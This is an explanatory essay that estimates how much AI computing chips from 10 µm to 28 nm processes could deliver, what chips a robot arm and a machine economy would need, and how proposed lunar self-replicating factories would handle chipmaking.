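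The Minimal Fab and Fab2 both address this by shrinking every tool, but small tools lose a major advantage of older processing, the ability to treat a large area of silicon at once. A simple tube furnace can heat a hundred 100 mm wafers together, which have the same total area as 6,400 half-inch wafers. A tool that took one half-inch wafer a minute would need more than four days to process that many. Acid baths also handle wafers in batches. To produce chips in volume with simple equipment, a fab would therefore do better to use ordinary wafers of 50 to 100 mm, at least for the furnace and wet steps, even if it patterned them with electron beams.

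A fab that builds every tool in-house is still not self-sufficient. Fab2's tools need chips to steer the beam and control the pumps. A fab that could make those chips would remove one dependency, but like any other simple fab, it would still rely on chemical plants for its wafers and resist.

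## How much computing could simple chips deliver?

An accelerator is a chip, such as a GPU, built for the arithmetic that AI models need. A chip with 10 µm features does about 100,000 times less of this arithmetic per unit of energy than a current accelerator, and nearly a billion times less per unit of area. For a chip with 180 nm features, the gaps are about 100 times for energy and 4,500 times for area. But running a language model on old chips is more practical than these ratios suggest, because most of the silicon goes into memory, and old chips are less far behind in memory.

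### What one switch costs

When the output of a logic gate goes from 0 to 1, the power supply charges the wire and the transistors connected to it. If their capacitance is C and the supply voltage is V, the supply delivers a charge of CV at voltage V, which takes an energy of CV². Half of this energy turns into heat during charging, and the other half when the output returns to 0.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the average power of a gate in several processes. At 1.5 µm, a gate running at 29 MHz and 5 V uses 92 microwatts, or 3.2 picojoules per cycle. At 0.5 µm, a gate running at 100 MHz and 2.2 V uses 10 microwatts, or 0.1 picojoules per cycle. The feature size fell by a factor of 3 and the energy per cycle by a factor of 32, because the capacitance fell about sixfold and the square of the voltage about fivefold.

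In classical scaling, often called Dennard scaling, all dimensions and the voltage shrink by a factor K. Capacitance then falls by K and switching energy by K³. Gates also switch K times faster, and K² times as many fit in the same area. Halving the feature size and voltage should therefore cut the switching energy to an eighth.

This stopped working at about 90 nm, because lowering the supply voltage further would have meant lowering the transistors' threshold voltage too, and they would have leaked too much when off. *Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) lists normal supply voltages of 1.8 V at 180 nm, 1.0 V at 90 nm and 0.9 V at 28 nm. By its figures, going from 180 to 90 nm cut the energy per operation by a factor of 6.5. Going from 90 to 28 nm cut it by a factor of only 4, whereas classical scaling would have given 33.

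Engineers often compare chips from different nodes using equations that Aaron Stillmaker and Bevan Baas published in 2017, which cover 180 to 7 nm and are based on simulations and industry forecasts. *DeepScaleTool* (Sarangi and Baas, 2021) checked them against data from real chips. The equations predict that a circuit shrinks 110-fold in area between 130 and 7 nm, but the trend in Intel's published data gives a factor of about 755, so an estimate that spans many nodes can be wrong by several times. From 10 to 7 nm, the equations predict a 9 per cent reduction in power, whereas the manufacturer TSMC achieved 35 per cent.

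### From 10 µm to a current accelerator

An operation here is one multiplication or one addition, so multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a total counts as two. The table below counts 4-bit operations and assumes that a chip can do twice as many operations when the numbers have half as many bits, so an 8-bit operation counts as two and a 16-bit one as four. US export controls use the same rule when they rate chips by operations per second times bit length.

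The rule is crude, because a multiplier's size grows with the product of the lengths of its two inputs, so shorter numbers can save more than the rule implies. Floating-point numbers, which carry an exponent, also need extra circuits to align them before they are added. The 28 nm figures come from a chip that uses whole numbers, while the current accelerator uses 4-bit floating point.

| Node | Operations per second per watt | Operations per second per cm² | Memory bits per cm² |
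|---|---|---|---|
| 10 µm | 10⁸ | 10⁶ | 10⁴ |
| 1 µm | 2 × 10⁹ | 10⁹ | 2 × 10⁶ |
| 180 nm | 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10⁸ |
| 90 nm | 6 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹² | 8 × 10⁸ |
| 28 nm | 2.5 × 10¹² | 6 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁰ |
| Current accelerator | 10¹³ | 9 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁰ |

The last row describes the GPU in Nvidia's GB300, from 2025. It does 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second on about 16 square centimetres of silicon and uses 1,400 watts. The 28 nm row describes Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, from 2015, which does 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second on about 3.3 square centimetres and uses up to 75 watts.

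No one made such accelerators at the older nodes, so those rows are estimates. The 90 and 180 nm rows are based on Google's chip, scaled by Khazraee and colleagues' factors for energy, speed and density. The 1 µm row extends the 180 nm estimate by classical scaling, with a 5 V supply. The 10 µm row assumes NMOS at 5 V, whose standing current uses about twice as much energy as switching. CMOS of that period would have been no better, since it ran at around 10 V, and doubling the voltage quadruples the switching energy.

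Counting gates provides a check on the energy estimate at 1 µm. A circuit that multiplies a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one and adds the result to a total needs roughly 350 gates. Based on the MIT figures, each gate would use about 2.1 picojoules per cycle at 1 µm and 5 V, so the multiplication and addition together would take 0.7 nanojoules, compared with the 0.9 implied by the table. Counting gates this way also gives 20 to 30 times more operations per square centimetre at 1 and 10 µm than the table does, mainly because Google's chip uses only about a quarter of its area for multipliers.

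These are all peak figures. Khazraee and colleagues modelled a complete 28 nm server for neural networks, including cooling and power supplies, which would deliver about a fifth of the table's operations per watt.

The memory column is for dynamic memory and is based on the approximate size of commercial chips of each period. At about 1 µm and below, these chips depend on special capacitors that an ordinary logic process can't make. Static memory needs no capacitors but takes up more area per bit. The MIT notes give 111 square micrometres for a static cell at 0.8 µm and 21 at 0.35 µm, or 0.9 and 4.8 million bits per square centimetre, not counting the circuits that read and write them.

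### A language model with 8 billion parameters

Language models with 8 billion parameters are small by current standards but can hold a conversation, summarise a text and write simple programs. The parameters, or weights, are numbers fixed during training. At 4 bits each, they take up 3.2 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 4 gigabytes. The largest memory chips of 1970 held 1,024 bits, so storing the model would have taken about 31 million of them.

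The model writes in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. For each token, the computer has to read every weight, multiply it by another number and add up the results. Ten words a second is about 13 tokens a second, so the computer has to perform 2.1 × 10¹¹ operations and read 4.3 × 10¹¹ bits from memory every second.

| Node | Silicon for memory | Silicon for arithmetic | Wafers | Power |
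|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 µm | 320 m² | 18 m² | 170,000 of 50 mm | 200 kW |
| 1 µm | 1.6 m² | 0.02 m² | 91 of 150 mm | 9 kW |
| 180 nm | 160 cm² | 1 cm² | half of one 200 mm wafer | 220 W |
| 90 nm | 40 cm² | 0.1 cm² | 6% of one 300 mm wafer | 35 W |
| 28 nm | 3.2 cm² | under 0.01 cm² | 0.5% of one 300 mm wafer | 9 W |
| Current | 0.8 cm² | negligible | 0.1% of one 300 mm wafer | 2 W |

The wafer counts assume that every chip works and none of the wafer is wasted. Running the model also requires storing data about the conversation so far, but for a thousand words this adds only about 2 per cent to the memory needed.

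Memory takes up at least 95 per cent of the silicon at every node, so an error of a factor of 20 or 30 in the arithmetic density would hardly change the number of wafers. Reading the weights also takes most of the power, since each weight is used only once per token. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) puts the energy for reading dynamic memory at about 5 picojoules per bit, and for a 16-bit floating-point operation at 0.15 picojoules. Fetching a 4-bit weight therefore takes over a hundred times as much energy as an operation on it.

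For older memory, the power column assumes 20 picojoules per bit at 28 nm, scaled to older processes in the same way as the arithmetic. This gives 0.5 nanojoules per bit at 180 nm and about 20 at 1 µm. The 1 µm figure fits one-megabit chips of the time, which drew about 0.3 watts and delivered one to four bits every 200 nanoseconds, or 15 to 60 nanojoules per bit. At 10 µm, half of the 200 kilowatts goes into refreshing the memory, because a chip of 1970 had to rewrite every bit 500 times a second.

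The step from 1 µm to 180 nm matters most. It cuts the machine from about 90 wafers to half a wafer, and its power use from that of several houses to that of a desktop computer. At the 2016 wafer costs in *Moonwalk*, and if memory cost the same per wafer as logic, the half wafer would cost about $400 and the equivalent at 28 nm about $35.

Making the chips takes energy too. *Economic and embodied energy analysis of integrated circuit manufacturing processes* puts this energy at 9 to 38 megajoules per square centimetre, with older nodes at the lower end. At 9 megajoules, the chips for the 180 nm machine would take about 400 kilowatt-hours to make, as much as the machine uses in two and a half months.

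### Language models on 1990s computers

People have run modern language models on old computers, though only very small ones. In December 2024, EXO Labs, a company that makes software for running AI on ordinary devices, bought a Pentium II computer on eBay for £119. It had a 350 MHz processor, 128 megabytes of memory and Windows 98, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI language model runs on a Windows 98 system with Pentium II*. The team compiled a short program for running models with a 26-year-old compiler, and reported these speeds in EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98*:

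| Model size | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 260,000 parameters | 39.31 |
| 15 million | 1.03 |
| 1 billion | 0.0093 (estimate) |

The largest model didn't fit into memory, so EXO Labs estimated its speed from tests on part of the model and from the speed of the disk. The estimate was one token every 108 seconds. The two smaller models write simple children's stories. Hackaday's *Modern AI On Vintage Hardware* (2025) points out that very small models can be coherent and useful if their task is narrow enough.

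A slightly larger model, with 50 million parameters, has run on a 1 GHz Athlon, a processor first sold in 1999. The model's maker, SupraLabs, says a user reported about 1.3 tokens a second and called the model "somewhat silly and inconsistent".

Running the 15-million-parameter model, the Pentium II did about 31 million floating-point operations a second, or one every 11 clock cycles. Running the 8-billion-parameter model at ten words a second would take about 6,900 such processors, which would draw about 140 kilowatts at roughly 20 watts each. A circuit designed for the task and made on the Pentium II's 250 nm process would use about 3,000 times less energy for the same arithmetic, if the scaling from Google's chip holds. Better software would reduce that difference, since the Pentium II could start an operation in nearly every cycle.

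Even 10 µm chips could run the smallest of these models. At 4 bits per weight, its 260,000 parameters fit on about 1,000 one-kilobit memory chips, a quarter as many chips as the Apollo Guidance Computer had. With perfect yield, the memory chips would take up five or six 50 mm wafers.

### The CSET estimate

The best-known estimate of what it costs to use older nodes for AI comes from *AI Chips*, a 2020 paper by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group. Khan and Mann concluded that older AI chips cost at least ten times as much overall as the best ones of the time, and that this made it "virtually impossible" to develop and run cutting-edge AI without the newest chips.

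They took a hypothetical 5 nm GPU of 610 square millimetres with 90.7 billion transistors, according to eeNews Europe's *AI report compares 5nm and earlier node wafer costs*, and asked what the same number of transistors would cost at other nodes. *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* reproduces part of the result:

| | 16/12 nm | 10 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
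| Price per wafer | $3,984 | $5,992 | $9,346 | $16,988 |
| Price for the GPU's transistors | $331 | $274 | $233 | $238 |

Transistors cost only 1.4 times as much to buy at 16 nm as at 5 nm. The large extra cost of using older chips came from electricity, because a chip that runs all day can cost more to power than to make. Old chips would therefore be less of a disadvantage in an economy with cheap electricity than for the companies Khan and Mann had in mind.

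Scotten Jones, whose company sells cost models to chipmakers, argued in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* (2020) that CSET's wafer prices were wrong because it depreciated equipment incorrectly and assumed the same profit margin at every node. He found the 90 nm price too low and the 5 nm price too high, though not by a factor of ten, so correcting them makes the old nodes less competitive on price.

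Leading-edge wafers have become more expensive since then. HWCooling's *TSMC’s 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* cites reports of $18,000 to $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer and about $30,000 for a 2 nm one. Accelerators have improved faster than wafer prices have risen. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that computing per watt in large AI systems grew 1.34-fold a year, almost entirely because of better chips. At that rate, an unchanged chip would have fallen behind by another factor of nearly six between 2020 and 2026.

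Much of this progress did not come from smaller transistors. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* compares the GB300 with Nvidia's P100, a 16 nm GPU from 2016, and finds about 200 times the performance at 5.5 times the price. The P100 used 300 watts, so performance per watt rose about 43-fold. Foundries' claims for each generation suggest that smaller transistors account for a factor of about four in that gain. Most of the remaining factor of ten probably came from circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices, which the P100 lacked. A chip designed today for the 16 nm node could include such circuits, so using an old node would limit performance less than the P100's figures suggest.

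### Ways to get by with less

Specialised circuits give the largest gain over ordinary processors. Khan and Mann put the advantage of AI chips over general-purpose processors at tens to thousands of times. Khazraee and colleagues found that their neural-network chip would do about 116 times as much work per watt as a GPU from the same 28 nm generation. For Bitcoin mining, which repeats one simple calculation, a specialised 250 nm chip would use one-sixteenth as much energy as a 28 nm GPU.

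The gain from a purpose-built circuit is just as large at 10 µm. According to Intel's *MCS-4 Micro Computer Set* (1971), the Intel 4004 took 850 microseconds to add two eight-digit numbers, or about 100 microseconds per digit. Multiplying a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one and adding the result to a six-digit total takes about 18 such steps, or nearly 2 milliseconds. A purpose-built circuit would do it in about one microsecond and would be somewhat smaller than the 4004, which WikiChip lists at 12 square millimetres.

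The wafer and power estimates already assume specialised arithmetic, so this gain can't be counted again. But they also assume ordinary memory chips, which waste a lot of energy. A one-megabit chip at 1 µm senses about 2,000 cells at once but outputs only one to four bits. It also has to sense every cell about 125 times a second to refresh it, nearly ten times as often as the model needs the weights. If the multipliers were on the memory chip, reading the weights would take almost no energy beyond that used for refreshing. The 8-billion-parameter model would then need about 110 watts for refreshing and 100 watts for arithmetic at 1 µm, instead of 9 kilowatts. No one has built such a chip at 1 µm, and transistors made in a memory process tend to be slow.

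Designers can also build the weights into the chip itself. Willison (2026) reports that the Canadian start-up Taalas runs Llama 3.1 8B, an open model of the size used here, at 17,000 tokens a second. Its chip, made in a 6 nm process, has most of the weights fixed in its wiring and measures about 8 square centimetres. The same circuit at 130 nm would cover about nine 300 mm wafers, by the area factor of Sarangi and Baas. It would be slower than the original but still far faster than ten words a second, so it would use silicon for speed that the user doesn't need. Simple read-only memory would suit coarse chips better. It is dense and needs no refreshing, but because each chip holds different weights, each would need its own mask unless the fab drew the patterns with an electron beam.

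Weights can also be shorter than 4 bits. In BitNet, a design that EXO Labs describes, every weight is −1, 0 or 1, so multiplication becomes addition and subtraction. Each weight takes log₂(3) ≈ 1.58 bits, which cuts the memory by a factor of 2.5 compared with 4-bit weights. The saving in arithmetic matters little here because the memory dominates. A model has to be trained with such weights to work well, so the method doesn't help with most existing models.

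Running a machine more slowly reduces its power in two ways. Below the normal supply voltage, gates switch more slowly but use less energy each time. The cheapest Bitcoin chip that Khazraee and colleagues found for 250 nm runs at 1.08 V instead of 2.5 V, which cuts the switching energy by a factor of 5.4. At 180 nm, however, arithmetic uses only about 2 of the language model's 220 watts, so lowering the voltage of those circuits would save little. Writing one word a second instead of ten is more effective and cuts the power almost tenfold. Neither measure saves any silicon, because the machine still has to store all the weights. A magnetic disk could store them instead, but a disk of the late 1990s would need about seven minutes to read all 4 gigabytes, which the model needs for every token.

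Serving many users at once reduces the silicon and power needed for each. The machine can read each weight once and use it for the next token in 20 conversations. At 180 nm, total power would rise from 220 to about 355 watts because of the extra arithmetic and the data stored for each conversation. Each conversation would then take 18 watts and a thirteenth of the silicon it would need alone. This suits a factory with many robots better than an isolated machine.

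Better algorithms have made small models much more capable. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters. Four years later, Llama 3.1 8B beat it on standard tests with 22 times fewer parameters. No one knows how long this progress can continue. Some models also use only part of their weights for each token, which saves power but not memory.

| Measure | Silicon, times less | Power, times less |
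|---|---|---|
| Specialised arithmetic instead of ordinary processors | already counted | already counted |
| Multipliers on the memory chips | no gain | about 40 at 1 µm |
| Weights of −1, 0 or 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Lower supply voltage | none, or a loss | under 1.01 at 180 nm |
| One word a second instead of ten | no gain | nearly 10 |
| 20 conversations at once, for each | 13 | 12 |
| 1 billion parameters instead of 8 billion | 8 | 8 |

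Some of these gains multiply when combined. A model with 1 billion three-valued weights needs one-twentieth of the memory in the original example. At 1 µm, that memory would cover about 800 square centimetres, or five 150 mm wafers. With multipliers on the memory chips, the model could generate ten words a second on 20 to 30 watts. At 10 µm, it would still need 8,000 small wafers and 1.5 million memory chips.

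Training the model takes much more computing than running it. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, and training takes about six operations per parameter per token, usually with 16-bit numbers. That comes to about 7 × 10²³ operations. Finishing in a year with 180 nm chips would take about 1,400 200-mm wafers and a megawatt of power, even if every circuit ran at full speed all the time. India's government fab in Mohali could make that many wafers in less than three months. With 1 µm chips, it would take over 400,000 150-mm wafers and 40 megawatts. These figures leave out memory and the connections between chips, which would add a lot to both the wafer count and the power.

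### Yield and wiring

Defects would ruin some of the chips. At 1 µm, the 8-billion-parameter model needs about 30,000 one-megabit chips of half a square centimetre each. The 6502's makers had about 3.5 fatal defects per square centimetre. By the formula exp(−AD), where A is chip area and D is defect density, only 17 per cent of the memory chips would work, and the model would need about 530 wafers instead of the 91 needed if every chip worked. With quarter-megabit chips, 65 per cent would work and 140 wafers would be enough, but someone would have to connect 122,000 chips. Memory makers can save some defective chips by adding spare rows of cells to replace bad ones. But 1 µm features are more sensitive to small particles than the 6502's were.

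| | Defects per cm² | Working 1-kilobit chips at 10 µm | 50 mm wafers for 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect process | 0 | 100% | 170,000 |
| Contact printing, mid-1970s | 9.5 | 39% | 440,000 |
| Zeloof's Z2 | 110 | 1 in 60,000 | 10 billion |

With a very large budget, a 1970s factory could in principle have made the memory for the model, but a home-built fab could not. The last row overstates the difficulty if defects cluster, as Zeloof's did. Under the formula for strong clustering, one chip in 12 would work, so two million wafers would be enough.

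Millions of chips are also hard to assemble and keep running. Each of the 31 million one-kilobit chips has about 18 pins, so the machine would need over 500 million solder joints. Even if the average chip lasted 10 million hours, or more than a thousand years, one would fail about every 20 minutes. The machine would have to detect faults and switch to spare chips while running.

Moving data between chips also takes more energy than moving it within one. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* estimates that today's chips use 0.6 picojoules to send a bit across a chip and 1 to 10 picojoules to send it to another chip. At 5 V, a connection with a capacitance of 30 picofarads takes up to 750 picojoules per bit.

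A machine can limit this traffic by keeping the weights on their chips and sending only the numbers they multiply and the results. A one-megabit chip holds a block of 512 by 512 four-bit weights. For each token, it takes in 512 numbers of 8 bits and puts out 512 sums of 16 bits. That is about 12,000 bits, 85 times fewer than the weights contain. At 1 µm this traffic would use only about 4 watts. A one-kilobit chip holds a block of 16 by 16 weights, and its inputs and outputs total 384 bits, only 2.7 times fewer than its weights contain. Splitting the memory into smaller chips raises the yield but loses most of this saving, so defects from a dirty process increase the wiring and power needed as well as the number of wafers.

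## Which chips would a machine economy need?

Running a language model is the hardest job chips would do in a machine economy. Most chips would do far simpler work, such as switching a motor's current or reporting a temperature. Chips of the 1960s and 1970s already did much of this simpler work.

### From power switches to AI models

Power switches turn the current to motors, heaters and chargers on and off. In 1966 General Motors built an experimental electric car, the Electrovair II, that controlled its motor with thyristors. These are large silicon switches that industry had made since the late 1950s. A thyristor stays on until its current stops, so the circuit needs extra parts to turn it off. Later power transistors don't need these parts.

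A power switch needs no fine features, but it needs purer silicon than logic does. When the switch is off, the voltage drops across a layer of silicon that has lost its mobile charges. A layer of thickness W can block

V = ½ E W

where E is the field at which silicon breaks down, about 200,000 volts per centimetre. Blocking 600 V therefore takes a layer 60 µm thick. The layer only gets that thick if the silicon contains no more than

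N = εE/(qW) ≈ 2 × 10¹⁴

dopant atoms per cubic centimetre (ε is silicon's permittivity and q the charge of an electron). That is about one atom in 200 million. The wafers for Zeloof's Z1 contained between two and twenty times as much dopant.

Many sensors need no chip. A thermocouple measures temperature with a junction of two metals, and a resolver measures a motor's angle with coils of wire. To measure current or position, a machine can use a Hall sensor, a piece of doped silicon that produces a small voltage in a magnetic field. Keyboards contained chips with Hall sensors by the end of the 1960s. Image sensors for cameras are harder to make. Fairchild sold one with 100 by 100 pixels by the mid-1970s, but a pixel stores charge much as a dynamic memory cell does, so metal impurities that hardly affect logic would spoil the picture.

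The American company Unimation's PUMA robot arm, from the late 1970s, is a good example of motor control. The controller of the PUMA 560 had one 6503 processor, a 6502 with fewer pins, for each of its six joints. A central computer sent each joint a new target every 28 milliseconds. Every 0.875 milliseconds, the joint's processor compared the motor's position with the target and corrected the current. At 1 MHz, it had 875 clock cycles for each correction, or roughly 250 instructions. Intel's 8048 of 1976, an 8-bit NMOS microcontroller, put a processor, a kilobyte of program memory and 64 bytes of working memory on one chip, which is enough to run a simple motor.

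Communication along a wire is also easy, and single chips did it in the early 1970s. Radio is where feature size starts to matter. The highest frequency at which a MOS transistor can amplify is roughly

f = μV/(2πL²)

where μ is the mobility of the carriers, V the gate voltage above the threshold and L the gate length. For an n-channel transistor with a 10 µm gate and V = 3 volts, f is about 240 MHz, and stray capacitance cuts this several-fold. That would do for short-wave radio but not for Wi-Fi at 2,400 MHz. The older bipolar transistor has an advantage here, because its speed depends on how deep the dopants diffuse more than on how finely a factory can print. Some silicon ones worked at around 1 GHz in the 1960s.

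How much computing a robot needs to perceive its surroundings depends on how fast it has to move. NASA's rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which landed on Mars in 2004, each used a 20 MHz processor of the 500 nm generation to find safe routes from pairs of camera images. They had to stop repeatedly to compute, so they averaged about a centimetre per second or less when they steered themselves. Stanley, the Stanford car that won a 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles, used six computers with processors of the 130 or 90 nm generation and covered 212 km in just under seven hours.

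Learned skills for handling objects take more memory. The control program that Stanford researchers published in 2023 for ALOHA, a pair of low-cost robot arms, has about 80 million parameters. Stored at 4 bits each, they would fill about 160 square centimetres of memory chips at 1 µm, nearly a whole 150 mm wafer, but only 1.6 square centimetres at 180 nm. OpenVLA, a 2024 model that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements, has 7 billion parameters, almost as many as the language model in the earlier estimates.

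Training large models is the one job that has always used fairly new chips. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 on 12 nm GPUs. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current wave of AI in 2012, needed only two 40 nm GPUs.

### One robot arm

Robot makers rarely publish chip counts, so this estimate is based on the circuit of a modern arm. Each joint has a motor with three windings, and each winding needs one switch to the positive supply and one to the negative, so a six-joint arm needs 36 switches. Each joint also needs three chips to drive the switches, two current sensors (the third winding's current can be calculated from the other two), a position sensor, a controller and a network chip. The table's entries for the shared power supply, the central computer and a camera are assumptions.

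| Type | Number | Oldest technology that has done a similar job |
|---|---|---|
| Power switches | 40 | Thyristors, 1960s |
| Switch drivers and voltage regulators | 24 | Bipolar chips, late 1960s |
| Current and position sensors | 18 | Hall sensors, late 1960s |
| Network chips | 7 | MOS, early 1970s |
| Joint controllers | 6 | 9 µm NMOS, 1975 |
| Central and safety processors | 3 | NMOS, mid-1970s |
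| Memory for the central processor | 4 | NMOS, late 1970s |
| Camera, vision processor and its memory | 6 | About 500 nm, 1990s |

That makes 108 pieces of silicon, not all of them integrated circuits. A commercial arm may have several times as many, because small protection and timing chips cost a few cents and designers add them freely. An electric car has far more. Even the average car in the US government's survey had over 1,700.

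Older processes would also need more chips for the same job. Four memory chips could hold 64 kilobytes in the 1980s, but the same amount took 32 of the 16-kilobit chips of the late 1970s. A fab limited to 1980 technology could still supply every chip in this arm except those for vision.

The quantities are small too. If half the chips work and each is the size of a 6502, a 50 mm wafer yields about 37 joint controllers, enough for six arms. The world installs about half a million industrial robots a year, and their joint controllers would take about 1,600 such wafers a week. The power switches would need more silicon. At a typical current density of 100 amperes per square centimetre, an arm's 36 switches, carrying 10 amperes each, would cover 3.6 square centimetres, three times the area of its six controllers.

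### NASA's lunar factory

Engineers who designed self-reproducing factories had to decide whether to include chipmaking. They measured closure, the share of its own parts and materials that a factory can make. NASA's 1980 summer study, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, produced the most detailed early design. Its chapter *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982) describes a 100-ton "seed" that unfolds on the Moon into a disc 120 metres across. The seed then makes 100 tons of its own components a year on 1.7 megawatts of solar power.

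The 100 tons and the one year were starting assumptions. When the team added up the subsystems, it got 63 to 146 tons and 0.5 to 11.5 megawatts. It called its figures crude estimates.

The seed's computers need 272 billion bits of memory, over a third of it for a map of the landing site. At 180 nm this memory would take four or five 200 mm wafers. At 1 µm it would take about 770 wafers of 150 mm, and at 10 µm about 1.4 million of 50 mm. The factory would have to make a full set of these wafers for every copy of itself, unless it stored most of the data on tape or disk.

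An appendix, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, puts the chip plant at 7 tons and 20 kilowatts. These figures come from a personal communication, and the main chapter's table seems to list only 3 tons for electronics. Neither estimate includes a list of machines. The appendix also says the team had not shown that the seed could make all its parts, because a full check would take tens of thousands of hours of work.

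How the plant would work is the subject of another chapter, *Automated Space Manufacturing Facility* (1982). It rules out ordinary photolithography and diffusion because lunar soil contains so little of many elements they need, especially the carbon and hydrogen in photoresist. The team wanted to use beams instead:

1. Grow oxide by heating the silicon in dry oxygen.
2. Shoot dopants into the silicon with a computer-controlled ion beam, ideally without a mask.
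3. Repair the crystal with a laser.
4. Etch with a beam of argon ions.
5. Evaporate aluminium with an electron beam.

Drawing with ions would be very slow. A typical source and drain dose of 10¹⁵ ions per square centimetre carries 160 microcoulombs, more charge than an electron beam needs to expose acrylic resist. At that dose, a focused beam of 1 nanoampere would take 44 hours to dope a full square centimetre. The plan also requires pure silicon crystals. The team didn't know how to make them on the Moon but thought it reasonable to assume that someone could.

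The argument from scarcity is weaker than it looks. The beam chapter rejects wet etching partly because the Moon could not conveniently supply much hydrofluoric acid, but the same study's ore refinery depends on that acid, and *LMF Chemical Processing Sector* lists it among the chemicals the factory makes for itself. The factory would also dig up about 4,500 tons of soil a year, which contains about 470 kilograms of carbon at the study's figure of 104 parts per million. A thousand small wafers with five layers each would need about 5 litres of photoresist. Carbon was less of a problem than the lack of a chemical plant to turn it into resist.

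No one built the seed or its chip plant. The ISS National Lab's *Manufacturing of Semiconductors and Thin-film Integrated Coating* describes a much more modest machine for the International Space Station, designed to deposit semiconductor and metal films in a small vacuum chamber. It relies on gas cylinders from Earth and a crew to service it.

### Vitamin parts

Earlier studies of space manufacturing proposed only 90 to 96 per cent closure. The rest would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", which are light but hard to make, such as chips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

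The NASA team found a similar pattern in raw materials. A factory built from the 84 elements that US industry uses would have to process about 3,000 kilograms of soil for every kilogram of product. A design that needs only 18 elements cuts the ratio to 45. Either factory could get over 90 per cent of its materials at a ratio of 14 or less, so the team suggested that it may be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95 per cent and import the rest. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports that the team's design goal was still a factory that supplied all its own materials and parts, including chips. Robert Freitas had co-edited the NASA study.

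Chips top everyone's list of vitamins because chipmaking equipment weighs so much more than the chips it makes. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chipmaking machine of several tons weighs about 35,000 times as much as the chips inside it. They calculate that at one chip a minute, the machine would need 24 days to make its own weight in chips. That is right only if each chip weighs as much as all the chips in the machine together, around 100 grams. If each chip weighed 0.1 grams, it would take over 60 years.

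But a machine needs only 100 grams of chips to copy itself, not its own weight in chips. That is a thousand chips, or 17 hours of work. So the weight of the equipment is a good reason to leave chipmaking out of a small seed, but it matters little in an economy that is already large, where one plant can supply thousands of machines.

### Imports first, chips later

Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, start too small to make chips and add them later. Metzger and his co-authors, who worked at NASA, modelled six generations of lunar machinery in a spreadsheet. The first weighs 7.7 tons and comes from Earth. It builds a cruder second generation, 2.5 times as heavy because its alloys are poor, and the technology then improves again:

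| Generation | Electronics | Share made on the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete machines from Earth | – |
| 2 | Crude resistors and capacitors at first, the rest imported | – |
| 3 | Circuit boards, with imported chips | 90% |
| 4 | The factory builds lithography machines | 95% |
| 5 | The factory makes chips | 99% |
| 6 | Everything | 100% |

With two years per generation, the fast version requires landing 41 tons from Earth and ends with 40,000 tons of equipment and up to 100,000 humanoid robots. The slow version requires landing 12 tons and ends with 156 tons of equipment and 60 robots.

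In the model, electronics can't be imported from Earth forever. In the paper's parts list, they make up about 390 kilograms of the first 7.7 tons, or 5 per cent. If they made up the same share of the final 40,000 tons and were all imported, they would weigh 2,000 tons, about fifty times as much as everything landed in the fast version. Metzger and colleagues find that within a few decades, launching even the chips alone would become too expensive.

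The spreadsheet doesn't show whether the factory could make the chips, because the percentages in the table are targets that the modellers entered. They set aside 80 tons of construction equipment and 10 tons of metal for dust-free laboratories, but leave out masks, yields and chemicals for chipmaking. They expect that in a couple of decades, robots will build lithography machines as easily as people do. They accept that the first lunar chips would have fewer transistors than chips from Earth, which fits the robot arm's modest needs. The early generations also depend on people controlling the robots from Earth, and a later paper, *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), calls a nearby human outpost highly desirable.

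Some of the simpler machines already exist. Metzger's team and its collaborators built chemical plants to process lunar soil and tested them on Mauna Kea, a volcano in Hawaii, in 2008 and 2010. They had also worked with field-tested robotic excavators and pavers. The paper reports no such tests of chipmaking equipment.

### Vacuum tubes

Alex Ellery, a space robotics engineer at Carleton University in Canada, would avoid chips. In *Is In Situ Electronics Fabrication Feasible on the Moon?* (2022), he concludes that it is feasible to make vacuum tubes on the Moon, but not transistors. In a tube, a hot filament gives off electrons, and the voltage on a metal grid controls how many of them reach a plate. A tube can switch and amplify like a transistor, but making one doesn't require a crystal, a clean oxide or a photoresist.

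Ellery told the news site 3DPrint.com that vacuum tubes need only nickel, tungsten, glass and Kovar, an alloy that expands with heat about as much as glass does (*Researchers Developing Self-Replicating 3D Printers for the Moon*). His slides on a NASA website describe a plan for a whole lunar industry that uses ten basic materials but still needs one import, salt.

A processor made of vacuum tubes would be impractical. A 6502 has about 3,500 transistors, not counting those used as loads, and a small tube uses about a watt to heat its filament. With one tube per transistor, six 6502s used as joint controllers would need about 21,000 tubes and 21 kilowatts to heat them. If a tube lasts 10,000 hours on average, one would fail about every half hour.

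Ellery therefore wants to replace the processor with small neural networks wired directly from tubes. A 3D printer would make each network to order from instructions in magnetic memory. Very simple behaviour needs few tubes. The robot "tortoises" that the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built in Britain in the late 1940s used two to steer towards light. But every connection in a hard-wired circuit needs its own component, so a network like ALOHA's would need about 80 million components.

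Ellery's group has printed motor cores and used a trial neural network to control a small rover. The network probably used ordinary components, because Ellery (2015) listed printed vacuum tubes among the things still to be demonstrated. An undated abstract for the British Interplanetary Society's *Extraterrestrial 3D Printing & In-Situ Utilisation To Sidestep Launch Costs* says only that such tubes may be possible.

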